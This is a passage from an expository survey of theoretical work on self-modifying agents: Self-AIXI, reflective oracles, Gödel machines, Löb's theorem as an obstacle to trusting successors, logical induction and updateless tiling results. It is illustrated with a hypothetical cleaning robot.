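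Normalisation may not help when the environment involves chance, as the robot's does if its camera has random noise. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to such environments, but they leave the question open. The theorem also gives no rate of learning. Joint AIXI's planning is limited too, because it looks ahead but its prediction of the next percept ignores the actions it intends to take later.

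### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), give the agent a separate model of itself. Self-AIXI has AIXI's mixture over environments and a second mixture, ζ (zeta), over policies. It updates ζ by watching its own actions, in the same way as it updates its beliefs about the environment by watching percepts. It then picks the action with the highest value of

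Q(h, a) = E[r + γV(ζ, h′)]

where r is the next reward. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI chooses only the present action and forecasts the rest.

Suppose there is no discounting and the robot can go either to the east wing, where it is sure to score 0.3, or to the lobby, where it will score 1 if it vacuums and 0 if it stands idle. If ζ assigns a probability of only 0.2 to the robot vacuuming in the lobby, the lobby is worth 0.2 and the robot goes to the east wing, whereas AIXI would go to the lobby at once. If a technician starts the robot in the lobby for a few mornings, it will vacuum there each time because that scores higher than standing idle. The robot will then assign a higher probability to vacuuming in the lobby, and once that probability passes 0.3, it will go there unaided.

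Without the technician, the robot might never find out how it would behave in the lobby. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but they have to assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its self-model is not much worse for situations it avoids than for those it enters. They conjecture that this holds except for some exotic classes of environment. They also assume that the class of policies in ζ contains Self-AIXI's own policy, and leave the choice of class to later work.

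Self-AIXI has an advantage over AIXI because it can store the results of earlier thinking in its self-model, while AIXI has to search through possible futures again after every percept. In experiments with computable approximations of both agents, the Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

A self-predicting agent can represent some edits naturally. If the keystrokes at the terminal are part of the history, ζ can include the policy "after this command, turn in circles", and the robot can see that the command is a bad idea. This is close to what the realistic agent does. But the convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it defines Self-AIXI as choosing the action with the highest Q-value after every history, even one that includes an edit.

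### Reflective oracles

Finding a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy is hard, because the agent computes a mixture over the whole class, which usually makes its policy harder to compute than any in the class. An agent that could compute an exact prediction of its own action could also contradict it, for instance by turning west whenever it predicts that it will turn east.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano removed the contradiction in 2015 with a device called a reflective oracle. An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary component that answers questions no program can answer. This one takes a program and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. For a program that always halts, the rules are:

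- if the probability is above p, the answer is yes;
- if it is below p, the answer is no;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, and may do so at random.

The program in the question may also consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". An oracle that always gave the same answer to this question would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the rules allow either answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that at least one oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

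When AIXI and its hypotheses can all consult a reflective oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. So its own policy can be one of its hypotheses, and there is no longer reason to treat its actions as adversarial. Wyeth and Hutter consider this "reflective AIXI" an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but without indicating when it has settled. No comparable result exists for AIXI.

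Recent work has applied the oracles to self-prediction. Self-AIXI needs the class that ζ covers to contain an optimal policy, and Wyeth and Hutter report that a 2025 paper they wrote with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor uses the oracles to construct such classes. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts, and what happens when several such agents meet and can learn about one another by learning about themselves.

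Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has limited computing power and is designed to rewrite itself. It runs two processes on one computer. One deals with the environment, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial software, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. The machine replaces its code as soon as it finds a proof of a statement of the form

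expected utility if the machine switches to the new code now > expected utility if it goes on searching

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the search might still find. If the cleaning robot were a Gödel machine and proved this statement for a new route planner, the proof would also show that waiting for an even better planner wasn't worthwhile. The rewrite may also replace the part of the machine that searches for proofs.

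The standard of proof is demanding because the machine may not find proofs for many useful edits in time, and some may have no proof at all.

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers define a related notion by behaviour instead of internal structure. An agent's loss in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score any agent in a given family achieves there. A Gödel agent is one whose largest loss is as small as possible. If the best scores in two buildings are 10 and 8, a robot that scores 10 and 3 has a largest loss of 5, while one that scores 8 and 6 has a largest loss of 2. The paper leaves open how Gödel agents relate to Gödel machines.

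Their framework also puts the agent and environment on a common clock, so slow thinking puts the agent at a disadvantage, as it does in Orseau and Ring's last model. Zimmermann and colleagues use "self-improvement" only for finding the same action sooner, and call finding better actions "adaptability".

### The Löbian obstacle

A Gödel machine may have reason to install a successor that also acts only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, show that the obvious way of approving such a successor fails. They call an agent "tiling" if its decision system approves the construction of highly similar agents, so that one design repeats over time like tiles on a floor.

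Let the robot reason in a formal theory T, which contains arithmetic and facts about the building. It takes an action b only if T proves "b is safe". It is considering a program that searches for proofs faster but follows the same rule and uses the same T. Its argument for installing the program would go like this:

1. The new program will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
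3. Therefore, whatever the new program does will be safe.

The robot can establish the first line by reading the program's code. The second line is the problem. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", the robot needs T to prove

□φ → φ

for every statement φ of the form "b is safe". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for any useful theory. It states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ itself. A robot whose theory supported line 2 for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including driving down the stairs.

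The short proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ (psi) that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Any theory with enough arithmetic can construct such a sentence.

1. Suppose T proves ψ. T can check that proof, so T also proves "T proves ψ".
2. Combining these with the meaning of ψ, T proves φ. So □ψ → □φ, and T can carry out this reasoning itself.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ.
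4. This is exactly what ψ states, so T proves ψ.
5. Since T proves ψ, it proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

If the new program supplies a proof that a particular action is safe, the robot can check each line and reach the same conclusion. But the robot has to approve the program before it knows which proofs the program will find, so it cannot check them first.

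This situation arises because a theory of trust has to allow for a successor whose actions its predecessor can't predict. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the "Vingean Principle", a name it takes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. If the robot could calculate every move of the new planner, it could make those moves itself. Trust therefore has to rest on more abstract properties of the successor.

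### Three generations

Löb's theorem doesn't stop a theory from proving that a weaker theory is reliable. The robot's designers can therefore define a sequence of increasingly strong theories. T₀ contains arithmetic and the facts about the building. T₁ adds to T₀ the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds to T₁ the assumption that whatever T₁ proves is true.

| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Can approve successors that act on proofs in |
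|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | No theory in the tower |

The first robot knows that its successor will take an action only if T₁ proves the action safe. Its own theory assumes that whatever T₁ proves is true, so the robot can conclude that its successor's actions will be safe. One of those actions may be to install a third program, which the same argument covers. The second robot reasons the same way about T₀.

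The third robot doesn't assume that what T₀ proves is true. It can still take actions that T₀ proves safe, and it can install a program simple enough to check case by case, such as a fixed route. It can't approve a program that searches for proofs as it does, even a copy of its own code that runs twice as fast.

Each generation also has fewer assumptions than the last, so the third robot may be unable to justify safe actions that the first could have justified. Starting at a higher level only delays the point at which the robot runs out of approvals. If it starts at T₁₀₀, it has 100. The designers could combine all the finite levels into one theory, which would let the first robot choose a successor at any level, but the level it chose, whether 1,000 or 1,000,000, would then fix how many approvals remain.

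### Proposed ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer methods that avoid the shrinking tower, but acknowledge that these only partly resolve the puzzle. One method uses the symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified whole number. Roughly, the theory includes the assumption that what it proves is true once κ is reduced by 1. The count still goes down with each generation, but because κ has no fixed value, parent and successor can use the same theory. The resulting guarantee is weaker, since it covers an unspecified number of steps.

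Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study the problem in a model based on Orseau and Ring's, where later versions of the agent are ordinary parts of the environment. Their agent has a component that may use any method to suggest an action or a rewrite, and a simple verifier that accepts the suggestion only if it comes with a proof. An agent that trusts its own theory too little can't justify even obviously safe rewrites, while one that trusts it too much can put off an important task forever.

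An agent can also trust its successors too much, which leads to the second failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the robot must empty its dust bag at some point, and each day's program may put the job off if it can prove that a later program will do it. Monday's program can prove that Tuesday's will either empty the bag or have a proof that a later program will. If Monday's program may assume that such proofs are true, it concludes that the bag will be emptied and leaves it alone. Tuesday's program uses the same argument about Wednesday's, and so on, so the bag is never emptied. The reasoning is circular in the same way as Löb's theorem, which derives φ from only the assumption that proofs of φ are reliable.

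*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* says the missing trust comes from outside the theory. It argues that every agent that acts on its logic must already believe the logic is sound, although the logic can't prove it. This seems right as a description of people and designers, but it is less clear how it helps the robot decide. If the robot uses this belief as a premise when it approves a successor, it is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory than T. A successor that will approve its own successors needs the same premise, so the first robot then has to trust the stronger theory.

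Real computers can check only proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch (2016) shows that such limits alone don't remove the obstacle by proving a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed. He also applies the theorem to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Programs that look for proofs about one another can reach mutual cooperation through a Löbian argument, even if their code isn't identical.

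### Probability in place of proof

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99 per cent confident in its successor's conclusions doesn't assert that they are all true. But it needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't worked out, such as whether a given program will ever steer into the stairwell.

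Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a way for a reasoner with limited time to assign probabilities to logical statements. Ordinary arguments for the laws of probability involve a bookmaker who offers bets and profits from anyone with inconsistent beliefs. This bookmaker is assumed to know every logical consequence of those beliefs, so it could exploit any reasoner with limited time. Logical induction requires only that no strategy that is feasible to compute can exploit the reasoner without limit. The reasoner starts with rough probabilities and improves them as it computes.

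Such a reasoner has a form of self-trust. In the long run, it gives a statement a probability of about 0.9 or more, conditional on its later self giving that statement a probability above 0.9. This is close to what the robot needed from line 2 of its argument. But the property holds only in the limit, and a robot that approves one bad successor early on may not get a chance to correct its probabilities.

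Logical induction also lacks a rule for choosing actions. The posts collected under LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* include *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*. Demski and colleagues explain two of the difficulties. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent shouldn't make commitments based on them. At any time, the inductor also has probabilities for only finitely many statements, all of them far shorter than a statement that lists all its later beliefs. They describe Bayesian Logical Induction, an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat that addresses the second difficulty, and conjecture that it can support a tiling theorem if it meets some further conditions.

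### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

The results that Demski and colleagues prove, which they call sketches, are about agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

Their main example shows why this matters for self-modification. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

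0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

An agent that reasons only from its present situation refuses to pay after seeing heads, because paying is then a pure loss. If it could edit itself before the coin toss, it would install a program that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has nothing to gain from the edit.

In the formal model, the agent takes an action in response to each observation, and some actions are self-modifications that force it to respond in a particular way to another observation. Each self-modification has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't change the agent. For example, the robot can type a command that makes it vacuum whenever it sees mud, or it can only pretend to type it. Demski and colleagues also assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends on the agent's outward behavior and not on whether a self-modification produced it. This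 assumption is close to the modification-independence of Everitt and colleagues.

An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, some policy without it leads to the same behaviour, and by fairness is worth as much. But this agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decisions to trust, and Demski and colleagues don't find the theorem satisfying.

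An agent that chooses one action at a time has to rely on its other choices, and it may have good reason not to trust them. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of the first press. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice has a 0.8 probability of being red, the expected value of pressing red is $4 and of pressing green $2. It therefore presses red both times, and would gain from an edit that made it press green both times.

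The most informative theorem assumes that there are no such traps, that each edit changes only one response, and that the agent knows its decision rule but not which decisions will result. Under these assumptions, typing the command about mud is worth as much as pretending to type it and being a robot that vacuums when it sees mud. The robot knows that when it sees mud, it will choose the best response by its own rule, which is at least as good as vacuuming. So it loses nothing by pretending to type the command, or by doing something better.

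This satisfies the Vingean Principle, since the robot trusts its later choices without predicting them. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must know, or overestimate, the value of its best later action before it knows what that action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also needs a self-referential probability distribution, which they do not explicitly construct. They expect that a theorem for agents that learn will always have to restrict edits somehow, because an agent never observes all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

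The theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to edit itself. If the agent is indifferent between editing and not editing, the theorem alone doesn't rule out an edit.

### Why the realistic agent needs no proof

The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues also decides which successor to install, but none of these difficulties appears in Theorem 16. This is because the last term of the agent's value function, V(π_next, h′), is the value of everything the successor will do, and the formula treats it as a number the agent already has. To calculate that number, the agent would have to know the successor's action after every history that could occur, and what that successor's own successors would do. An agent that knew all this would not need to trust its successor's reasoning. It would never have to infer "b is safe" from "the successor will have proved that b is safe", because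 it could look up b and its results.

The realistic agent therefore avoids the Löbian obstacle by ignoring the Vingean Principle. Theorem 16 is still correct, but it describes an agent that can predict every action of any program it might install. The cleaning robot can't do this for a planner better than its own, so it has to replace V(π_next, h′) with an estimate, a test or a proof. An estimate or a test reintroduces the errors of choice that Tětek and colleagues showed can grow with each step, and a proof reintroduces the Löbian obstacle.
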